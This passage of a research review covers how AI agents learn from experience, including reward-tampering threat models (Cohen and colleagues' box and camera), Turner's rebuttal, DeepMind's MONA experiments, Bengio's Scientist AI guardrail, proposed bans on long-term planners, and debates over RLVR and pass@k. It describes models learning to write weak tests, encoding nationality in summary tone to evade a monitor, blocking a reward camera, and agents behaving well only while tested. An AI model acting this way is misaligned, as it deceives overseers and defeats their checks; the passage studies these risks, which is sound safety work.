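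The researchers compared the trained coach with an untrained one and with an actor that simply reread its whole first attempt. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and task | First attempt | After rereading | Untrained coach | Trained coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 7.4 | 36.5 | 23.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 3.8 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 61.4 | 54.3 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
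| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 67.7 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 82.9 |

In the games, where the actor has to discover the rules by playing, an untrained coach's advice was less useful than the raw record of the first attempt, and training the coach made a large difference. In mathematics, most of the gain came from having a coach, even an untrained one.

A second attempt takes more computing, so Chen and colleagues also doubled the maximum length of the actor's answers in mathematics. With longer answers, the smallest model scored 67.9 percent, about the same as the 67.8 percent it reached with one round of coaching. For the 4-billion-parameter model, coaching was slightly better. Both models did clearly better than with longer answers when they had ten attempts and a coach that updated its advice each time, reaching 71.0 and 82.6 percent respectively.

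All these scores come from retrying the same problem, as in Reflexion. Chen and colleagues therefore trained other coaches, rewarding them when their advice helped with different problems. In both games this advice greatly raised success on new grids, and it transferred better than advice from coaches trained on retries. In mathematics there was little to carry over, because each problem already states everything the actor needs to know.

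### Training the agent to keep its own store

*MetaExp* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changes the acting model's weights only once, before the job begins, to make the model better at keeping and using a store in general. The weights then stay fixed, and the agent starts each new kind of work with an empty store. The store holds reusable instructions in the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic described in 2025.

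The training tasks come in 1,000 families of five. In half of the families, every task uses the same unfamiliar tools on different data, so lessons about the tools remain useful. In the other half, the tasks share a hidden procedure while the tools and subject change. For example, one task might be to match invoices to orders and the next to match laboratory samples to a register. Li and colleagues mixed in some unrelated tasks so the model would also learn when to ignore a lesson. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, worked through each family in order, solving tasks and updating its store. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5, a model with 122 billion parameters, to imitate 4,956 of GLM-5.2's successful trajectories.

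For the main test, each model built a store of up to ten skills from 40 spreadsheet tasks and then attempted 350 others. The table gives the percentage of those 350 that it solved, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Empty store | After 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 88.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5, untrained | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5 with MetaExp | 65.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 with MetaExp, related subjects removed | 62.7 | 72.0 |

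Two capable models did worse after reading their own notes, so being good at a task doesn't make a model good at learning from it. The trained model gained 8.5 points. General improvement from copying a stronger model can't explain this gain, because the trained model did worse than the original when the store was empty. It gained just as much when Li and colleagues removed business, finance and software tasks from its training.

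The lower starting point also makes the practical benefit smaller than 8.5 points. The trained model with a full store scores 4.6 points higher than the original model without one, or 3.1 points higher when trained without related subjects.

On AutomationBench, where agents carry out office work across several apps, the trained model's score rose from 14.5 to 29.3 percent, about twice the untrained model's gain. On another benchmark, where every model received the same expert-written skills, the trained model scored 41.4 and the untrained model 33.3. The training therefore seems to improve how the model uses lessons as well as how it writes them. In these experiments, though, an evaluator gave the agent detailed feedback after every practice task, which is more than most workplaces would provide.

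The gains were smaller on APEX-Agents, a set of long professional tasks, where the trained model rose from 12.2 to 14.0 percent. It improved in law and management consulting but lost 2.5 points in investment banking, where the untrained model gained 3.7. Li and colleagues attribute part of the difference to strict marking, which requires exact values. They also found that the agent had applied some skills it wrote for one case too widely, spoiling otherwise correct solutions.

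## The case for limiting what learning agents may aim at

Developers collect an agent's lessons, whether in its weights or in a text file, to make it better at reaching its goals. Some researchers think this becomes dangerous once the agent is capable enough. They argue that an agent that plans far ahead to increase its reward will eventually try to take control of the reward, and will then have a reason to resist anyone who could take that control away. They propose limiting how far ahead agents plan, building predictors that have no goals, or forbidding the most capable long-term planners.

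### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give the designers more than any real designer has. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how well the world is going. A camera points at the box, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The CoastRunners score was a bad measure of a well-run race, but this measure is perfect. The argument then goes as follows:

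1. The agent has to work out from experience what causes its reward.
2. Two explanations fit everything it has observed. The reward may be the number on the box, or it may be the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two are always equal.
3. The agent can find out which explanation is right by putting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.
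4. The reward rises to 1, because it does in fact come through the camera. The agent can now get full reward without improving anything in the world.
5. The agent has a reason to protect this arrangement. People might remove the paper or switch the agent off, and every extra precaution makes that a little less likely. Such an agent could find a use for almost any amount of energy and material, including what people need to live.

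The test is worth running even if the agent assigns the camera explanation a low probability. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and fetching the paper reduces its reward by 0.1. If the camera explanation is right, the trick adds 0.4 at every step, or 400 in total. At a probability of only 1 percent, the expected gain is 4, forty times the reward lost by fetching the paper. With a single step left, the expected gain would be 0.004, which is less than the loss, so the agent would not run the test.

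In Cohen and colleagues' terms, the agent can't tell the message from what the message refers to. People send a high reward to say that something in the world is good, and the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending itself. No observation can refute that conclusion. User feedback has the same weakness, since it also reaches the agent through a channel that the agent might control. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes sees this problem in Silver and Sutton's plan. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

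### What the argument assumes, and what Turner denies

The conclusion depends on several assumptions about the agent and its surroundings:

- It forms hypotheses at least as well as a person does, so it thinks of the camera explanation.
- It weighs the cost of an experiment against the value of the answer, and acts accordingly.
- It has no overwhelming initial bias toward the box explanation.
- The experiment is cheap.
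- Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of the reward.
- It can outplay the people who try to stop it.

The fifth assumption is false for AlphaZero, which can only make moves on a board. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, says it is also false for any AI with a few simple actions, but that internet access makes many complex actions possible. A coding agent with a command line and a network connection is much more like the agent in the argument.

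Alex Turner, another safety researcher, denies a more basic premise, that the trained agent picks its plans by the reward it expects from them. Cohen and colleagues assume this about the agents they analyse. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can have only one. He doesn't expect training to produce such agents. In his view, reward strengthens whatever the network was computing when the reward arrived. If a coding agent has earned its rewards by reading error messages and fixing bugs, training has strengthened those habits, but not tampering with the grading script, because the agent never did that.

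The CoinRun agent learned to go right, although only coins earned reward. That fits this account, but it is hardly reassuring about what other agents will learn.

In 2023 Turner added a note that limits his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a learned world model. These methods include PPO and GRPO, so the essay covers much of how language models are currently trained. It doesn't cover agents that plan with a world model, such as OaK and the agents that Silver and Sutton want.

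Lifelong learning also makes Turner's reply less reassuring. *Two notions of a goal* points out that a continual learner keeps changing as it acts, unlike a model whose training has ended. If such an agent finds a way to tamper with its reward, even after years of doing its task properly, the resulting reward can still make it more likely to tamper again.

### MONA: planning only as far as the overseer can follow

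The camera trick pays because the agent has many steps in which to enjoy it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove this incentive with a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r + g·V(s′)

which is the step's reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. MONA favours the action with the highest

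r + A

where A is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this forecast without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still carry out a plan of many steps, but training teaches it only plans whose steps each look useful to the overseer. Fetching the sheet of paper would earn it nothing. If the paper were already in its hand, though, covering the camera would take one step, and MONA would not prevent it.

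Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that bad code could pass. For example, if the problem is to recognise prime numbers, a program that always answers "no" will pass ten tests that include no primes. The model's measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

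In the second, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet rarely set off the monitor, because it had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and an English one with identical finances as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

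The third environment was a simple grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. If the agent pushes one box in as intended and takes 10 steps, it earns 0.90. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in, which earns 1.75 if it takes 25 steps. Agents with a long planning horizon learned to do this. The MONA agent did not, because blocking the camera used up a step and earned no approval.

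Approval protects against such tricks only if it doesn't depend on results. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate model with fixed weights finish each task, and used that model's score as the approval for the summary. The trained model soon learned to hide nationality in the summary for the other model to pick up.

MONA therefore rules out the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton want for long-term success. It relies on approval, which they call prejudgement, and so brings back the ceiling they object to. A MONA agent advising the poor sleeper would keep recommending the expert's favourite plan and never discover the one that works best. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. They say MONA would have made it difficult or impossible to learn AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.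 They argue that accepting it is worthwhile only when people can no longer tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one, and they advise against using MONA on today's systems.

An agent could also cheat within a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected answers, or an agent could persuade the overseer to approve a bad action. The developers have to make each step small enough to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

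### A predictor with nothing to gain

MONA still trains an agent, whereas Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants the most capable part of a system not to be an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with Cohen and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts what will happen without trying to influence it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, describes how it would work.

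The system first separates what people have said from what is true. Suppose a forum post claims that restarting the server fixes a bug. The training data record that a certain user wrote this on a certain date. The predictor treats "restarting the server fixes the bug" as a separate statement and has to estimate its probability. A language model trained on the same post learns to write as that user would, whereas the predictor learns to explain why the user wrote it. One possible explanation is that the claim is true.

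For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that could help answer them. Suppose a coding agent is about to run a clean-up script, and the question is whether this will destroy customer data. The Explainer proposes the statement that the script is connected to the live database, and the predictor gives that a probability of 0.3. It puts the chance of data loss at 0.9 if the script is connected and at 0.01 if it isn't. The overall chance of data loss is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.277, or about 28 percent, and a person can read the reasoning behind it.

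A guardrail then decides whether the agent may act. It compares the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), with and without the action:

excess = ln(odds of harm with the action) − ln(odds of harm without it)

If the chance of losing the data without the script is 0.1 percent, the excess is −0.96 + 6.91 = 5.95, so the guardrail, with a threshold of 1, blocks the script. The comparison with doing nothing matters in situations that are already dangerous. Medical advice that lowers a patient's risk of death from 30 to 25 percent has a negative excess, so the guardrail allows it.

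Never using the consequences of the predictor's own answers in training is meant to keep it from developing goals. Suppose developers train several versions of a program that forecasts bank failures, publish the forecasts and keep the most accurate version. A version that causes a run on a healthy bank by predicting its failure would score well. Bengio and colleagues therefore train the predictor on a fixed dataset and forbid developers from using later results to choose between versions. What happened to the bank may enter the data for a future training run as an ordinary observation. The Scientist AI can thus learn from a record of events, but not from whether its own outputs succeeded, which Silver and Sutton's agents would mainly learn from.

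Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They group possible predictors by how well each meets the training objective, and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers to safety questions, and that C is small because nothing in training directly rewards such answers. They do not measure either value, so the theorem is reassuring only to the extent that these arguments are convincing.

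Separating claims from facts may also offer a way around the problem of the box and the camera. "The camera reads 1" and "the box shows 1" are different statements, so someone can ask the predictor about the second. This helps only if the predictor has learned to connect the second statement with the box itself. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that it will, but concede that they haven't fully solved the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. They specify what the separation must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

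### LawZero's progress

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. It had 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026. Its immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies' models, and it was seeking Canadian government money to expand and pay for computing. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test the main components at scale.

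The published results are still mostly theoretical. LawZero's *Research* page lists a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on whether existing language models notice changes to their internal activity, but no trained Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety paper, claims "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but the paper says that competitive performance depends on further assumptions.

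Computing power may be the greatest practical obstacle. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore need computing power comparable to that of the leading laboratories, and it hopes a small demonstration will persuade governments, donors or the laboratories to provide it.

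Bengio has become more worried about time. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he told CBS News that LawZero had moved to shorter-term goals (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). It now wants to show soon that a different kind of training can avoid reward hacking.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

Researchers can adopt MONA or the Scientist AI voluntarily, but neither stops anyone else from building an unrestricted agent. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024), which Bengio co-wrote, proposes a legal limit. Governments would bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Developers would also have to report relevant work.

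The proposal applies before an agent exists, on the grounds that testing can't be relied on to reveal the danger. An agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over, whereas a new drug can't hide its side effects during a trial. Testing the agent with a real opportunity to escape human control would itself be dangerous.

Turner's reply is weaker here. The *Science* article argues that long-term planners in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist control, including those that don't seek reward. For example, an agent that wants pizza itself will get less of it if someone switches the agent off.

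Regulators would still have to decide which agents to cover. Computing power used in training is easy to measure, but *Position* (2025) considers it a poor guide to the risk from agents and proposes regulating them by the sequences of actions they can carry out autonomously. Experience stores make the decision harder, because a company could take a model that was legal to train, add a harness and a file of notes, and have it pursue one goal for months without changing its weights.

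### Whether valuable work needs long-term goals

The leading companies are building agents because they want systems that can do almost any job a person can. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that executives such as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, justify this goal by saying such systems could cure diseases and solve climate change. Much of that work takes years, and the early steps make sense only in light of the final result. If agents can't learn from that result, they may miss the best strategies.

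Bengio calls this a false choice. A system can predict distant consequences without pursuing them, so it could estimate which of fifty drug candidates is most likely to work in five years' time, and people could then make the decision. This seems right for tasks with a few important decisions. It is less convincing for a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments, each depending on the last, because people would have to make or approve every choice. MONA would help where an overseer can judge each experiment in advance, but an agent trained with it would be slower to find a line of research that looks pointless until it succeeds.

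Restricted systems would therefore probably miss some valuable discoveries, and a company that used them could fall behind one that didn't. Supporters of restrictions can reply that this loss is acceptable if the alternative is an agent nobody can stop. They also need rules that bind every developer, because a careful company gains little safety if its competitors build the dangerous agent anyway.

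### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone who runs a predictor can also use it to pursue a goal. A short program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the goal, carry out the likeliest one and repeat. If the goal is to win a customer, and the predictor gives three draft emails a 20, 35 and 60 percent chance, the program sends the third. The predictor serves as a world model, and together with the program it forms a goal-directed agent, although nobody trained either part to pursue a goal.

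Bengio and colleagues accept this, and say their guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. In their design, any goal would be written in code that people can read, and the guardrail would screen every action. An honest operator could see the system's aims much more clearly than if they were hidden in billions of weights, but a dishonest one could remove the guardrail. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio concedes that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands, and says it also needs strong governance.

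Even when the operator is honest, a program that searches through many actions is more likely to get a harmful one past the guardrail than a person who asks a few questions. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly passes one harmful action in a thousand. A program that considers 10,000 harmful actions will find about ten that pass, and it will choose one of them if it serves the goal better than the safe alternatives. LawZero is now researching agents built on the predictor, which the 2026 safety paper does not cover.

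## Does trial and error produce abilities that human data does not?

The limits that Bengio, Cohen and others propose would mean giving up a great deal if agents that learn from consequences can discover things nobody has written down. Silver and Sutton expect such discoveries, and AlphaZero is their best precedent. It started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing itself, so its new strategies can't have come from human games. But most current agents start as language models trained on human text. Some researchers think trial and error teaches these models little that is new and mostly makes them do reliably what they could already do occasionally.

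### One attempt or 256

Suppose a coding agent fixes a certain bug in 2 percent of its attempts before training and in 60 percent afterwards. Its user will be delighted, but the agent could already fix the bug. To tell greater reliability from a new ability, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

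pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Before training, pass@1 is 2 percent and pass@256 is already 99.4 percent. Training multiplies pass@1 by 30, but pass@256 has almost no room to rise.

Researchers don't know p, so they let the model make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out how often k attempts drawn at random from the n would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent.

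Averaged over many problems, pass@k at a large k is roughly the share of problems that the model can solve at all. This share can fall while pass@1 rises. Suppose an agent fixes one bug in 50 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 100 and 0 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 26 to 50 percent, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent.

### The base model catches up

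Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested language models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models had 7 to 32 billion weights and had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the versions from before this training) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

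The trained models also mostly solved problems that their starting models could already solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved.

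Lucky guesses could produce a result like this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the base model occasionally got right without any reasoning, leaving 18 problems. They read the working behind correct answers to the hardest of these. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. The same reversal appeared in programming, where passing a full set of unit tests by guessing is almost impossible. Guessing probably accounts for a few of the base models' successes, but not for the general pattern.

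Trained models also give less varied answers, which makes repeated attempts less useful. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's output to match the base model's. Over many attempts, the trained model then did slightly better than before but still worse than the base model.

The measure can detect new abilities. A small model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. This is awkward for Silver and Sutton, since here imitation widened what a model could do and trial and error didn't. But imitation could only pass on abilities the teacher already had, and the result doesn't explain how the teacher got them.

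### How long the model trains

Yue and colleagues also followed one model as it trained by GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-style problems. The table gives the percentage it solved of those problems and of 821 similar ones that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
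| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the useful learning happened in the first 150 steps. Over the next 300, the model's single-attempt score rose 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones, so it was probably overfitting to the training problems. Most of the drop in its score at 256 attempts also came in this later period.

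The loss therefore looks more like a result of training too long on too few problems than of reinforcement learning in general. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms and found only small changes at 256 attempts. Three of the six scored slightly above the base model's 69.1 percent on the new problems (two at 69.2 and one at 69.7), and all six scored slightly above the base model on the easier MATH500 set. These results are stronger evidence that RLVR added little than that it took something away. The runs were short, however, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether models given much more training could pass the base model.

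*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers direct evidence that trial and error can produce abilities that human data does not. After each pass through the training data, the researchers retested the model on problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable, including problems from a benchmark outside the training set. The average hid these gains because the model also failed a growing number of problems that it used to solve. In another experiment, the researchers trained only on problems labelled 0 out of 8, apparently those that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

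The paper describes the newly solved problems as ones the base model "cannot reach at all", but 256 failures can't prove that. If the true success rate is 1 in 1,000, a model fails 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time. Given another 256 attempts at many such problems, with no training in between, the same model would solve about 23 percent of them. Training that raises the success rate to 1 in 100 would bring that figure to 92 percent. A fair test has to give the base model a second set of attempts too, and subtract the share of problems it solves by luck.

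To explain why training might lose old solutions, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them, and predicts that the losses will fall on those at the boundary of its ability. For example, a model might try algebra on a geometry problem 199 times out of 200 and a drawing once, when only the drawing works. If algebra earns rewards on similar problems, training may make drawings even rarer before the model has ever earned a reward for one. The researchers propose a training method that protects such rare solutions, but don't claim that it finds new ones. They argue that developers have to stop the losses before they can tell whether a model is gaining anything.

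### When sharper steps open new problems

Making a model's existing skills more reliable may also give it new abilities. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the chance of completing a long piece of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length, because every step has to be right. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 44,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises the rate for each step to 95 percent, the model succeeds about once in five attempts. It can then prove something it almost never could before, without having learned any new kind of step.

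Evidence from inside the models is also consistent with this. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing which outputs a model tends to produce, while barely changing its internal representations of reasoning errors. But arithmetic is an unlikely place to find new abilities, because pretrained models have already seen a lot of it.

A base model is also not limited to what people have written. A proof it reaches once in 256 attempts may be one that no human has ever produced. Yue and colleagues' results therefore bear on whether training goes beyond the base model, while Silver and Sutton's claim is about going beyond human knowledge. Yue and colleagues also point out that a program that picked words at random would find any solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. So a solution that a base model can produce may still be useless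 if finding it would take too long.

Yue and colleagues suspect that exploration is the main obstacle. A language model has vastly more possible actions than a Go program, so it relies on pretraining to guide it toward sensible attempts, but this also makes it less likely to try strange ones that might work. They think agents that interact with an environment over many turns might do better, but they tested only single answers.

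### AlphaProof and the perfect checker

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that it works in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every line of a proof. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, by Silver and Sutton's count. According to Nature Asia (2025), it then trained on 80 million mathematical statements that the system had automatically translated into Lean. These came without proofs, so AlphaProof had to learn from its own proofs that passed Lean's checks.

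On the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues let AlphaProof keep learning during the test. It generates variants of the problem, trains on them, and then tries the original again. If the task is to prove a formula for every whole number, a variant might be to prove it for even numbers only, or to prove a weaker version of it. Even if every attempt at the original problem receives a reward of 0, AlphaProof can solve some of the easier variants, learn from those rewards, and progress to harder ones.

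At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems. Their score was worth a silver medal and was the first by an AI system to reach medal level. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) notes that the systems needed several days of computation, while the students had nine hours.

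The problems were new, so AlphaProof can't simply have looked up the proofs. But the medal doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show how often the same network would have found those proofs before reinforcement learning if it had searched for as many days. Students also solve olympiad problems every year, so the result isn't evidence that AlphaProof had exceeded human ability.

AlphaProof's main advantage over most language-model training is its checker. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 produces a correct proof, and an unreliable checker accepts one bad proof in 1,000. Then 100,000 attempts yield one correct proof and about a hundred bad ones, all with the same reward, so training mostly reinforces mistakes. The rarer a discovery is, the lower the checker's false-positive rate must be. Matching only the final answer to a mathematics problem is an unreliable check by this standard,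 since it rewards bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number.

Lean practically never accepts a faulty proof, so AlphaProof can search for very rare successes with little risk that the proofs it finds are wrong. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. Mistranslations do little harm in training, because a proof of a mistranslated statement is still a valid proof. Anyone who wants an answer to the original question must also check the translation.

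### A learning rule found by trial and error

Trial and error can also improve on the learning methods that people invent. Human researchers devised the temporal-difference update and GRPO. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues instead learned the rule itself from agents' experience. Agents practised in many environments under an adjustable rule, and an outer process changed the rule so that agents following it would earn more reward.

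*Paper Notes* (2026), one reader's summary of the work, reports that the resulting rule outperformed earlier human-designed rules on Atari games. It also worked on three other benchmarks that were not used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, discovered using more varied environments, performed better still. The rule makes agents predict things nobody had told them to predict, such as an approaching large reward or how varied their later choices will be.

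This rule is a better example of discovery than most of the language-model results, because nobody wrote it and it outperformed rules written by people. The researchers still chose the games and decided what counted as success. Like AlphaZero, the system also had unlimited retries and exact scores. The result strengthens the case that trial and error can surpass human designs under those conditions, but it does not show that the same is true when those conditions are absent.

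An agent without a score to maximize needs another incentive to explore. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 ways to supply one. Some reward the agent for finding surprising outcomes, some for reaching situations it has rarely seen, and others for taking actions whose results it can tell apart. Each agent explored on its own and built a world model from what it saw. The researchers then used that model to train a policy for a task, with no further practice in the environment.

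In simulated bodies whose joints the agent could sense directly, several methods did as well as training on the task itself. Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, was harder. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best agent reached 51 percent of the score of one trained on the game's rewards. Methods based on simple surprise worked well there, but many others did no better than moving at random. Some kinds of curiosity can thus replace some of the missing reward. Keller and colleagues did not test language models, so the exploration problem that Yue and colleagues describe remains open.

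### What would settle the question

To show that trial and error had given a language model a new ability, researchers would need hard problems written after the model's training data ends, and a checker as strict as Lean. They would let the base model make, say, 100,000 attempts at each problem and keep only the problems it never solved. The base model's true success rate on any one of these would very probably be below 3 in 100,000. Next they would train the model by trial and error on other problems, without showing it solutions from people or stronger models. If the trained model then solved many of the remaining problems within a few attempts, and the base model still failed in another 100,000 attempts at each, luck could not explain the difference.

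This would still not show whether training produced a new kind of step or a better chain of old ones. To find out, researchers could take each line of the trained model's solution, give the base model all the lines before it, and measure how likely the base model is to write that line. If every line is fairly likely, training has made old steps more reliable, as in the 30-step proof. If the solution depends on a step that the base model almost never writes, even when given all the earlier lines, training has produced something that pretraining did not supply. If long training with varied exploration kept failing to produce such steps, Yue and colleagues' view would become much more convincing.

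Testing Silver and Sutton's claim requires harder problems that human experts have seriously tried and failed to solve. To support the claim, a model trained by trial and error would have to solve them, and an equally large model trained only to imitate people would have to fail with the same computing power for search.

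## How much do present agents improve with experience?

An agent can learn much that is new to it but already known to people. For example, a coding agent that joins a company has to learn how the company's own software behaves, which its training data may never have covered. Learn2Play Bench, the Continual Learning Exam and ARC-AGI-3, all from 2026, test this kind of learning. The first two keep the models' weights fixed, so anything an agent learns has to be in its notes, its records or its current input.

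### Separating learning from skill

Suppose two coding agents each do five tasks in a project with an unusual build tool, and hidden tests score every task from 0 to 100. Each agent's gain is the average of its last two scores minus the average of its first two.

| Agent | Scores on tasks 1 to 5 | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 82, 78, 81, 79 | 80 | −1 |
| B | 10, 20, 35, 50, 60 | 35 | +40 |
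| B, with its notes deleted after each task | 10, 14, 12, 20, 24 | 16 | +10 |

Agent A is far more useful than Agent B but has learned nothing. It may have had little to learn because it already knew the build tool from its training. Agent B learns fast, though it performs poorly. In the control (third row), B remembers nothing and still improves by 10 points, perhaps because the later tasks are easier. Experience therefore accounts for about 30 of the 40 points B gained.

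These scores don't show whether B understands the build tool or only remembers answers from this project. A transfer test would move B to another project that uses the same tool. A retention test would return it to the first project after months of other work, when newer notes might have crowded out the old ones. The comparison should also include compute, because if B rereads its whole history before every task, it may use more to score 60 than A uses to score 79.

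### Twenty games with invented rules

An agent that improves at a familiar task may only be recalling what it read in training. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing agents on 20 text games with invented rules, some of which go against common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. In another, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he refuses. The agent knows its goal and chooses from a list of actions. The same actions always have the same results, so the game itself involves no luck.

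Agents play most games for five rounds and the five hardest for ten, and each hard game counts three times as much in the results. Every agent does this three times, starting from scratch each time. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the best possible score in 14 of the games and an estimate or a partly proven figure in the others.

Li and colleagues compared eleven models in OpenCode, a harness that lets a model run programs and keep files. The gain is calculated as in the example above, except that the ten-round games use three rounds at each end:

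| Model | Best round | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
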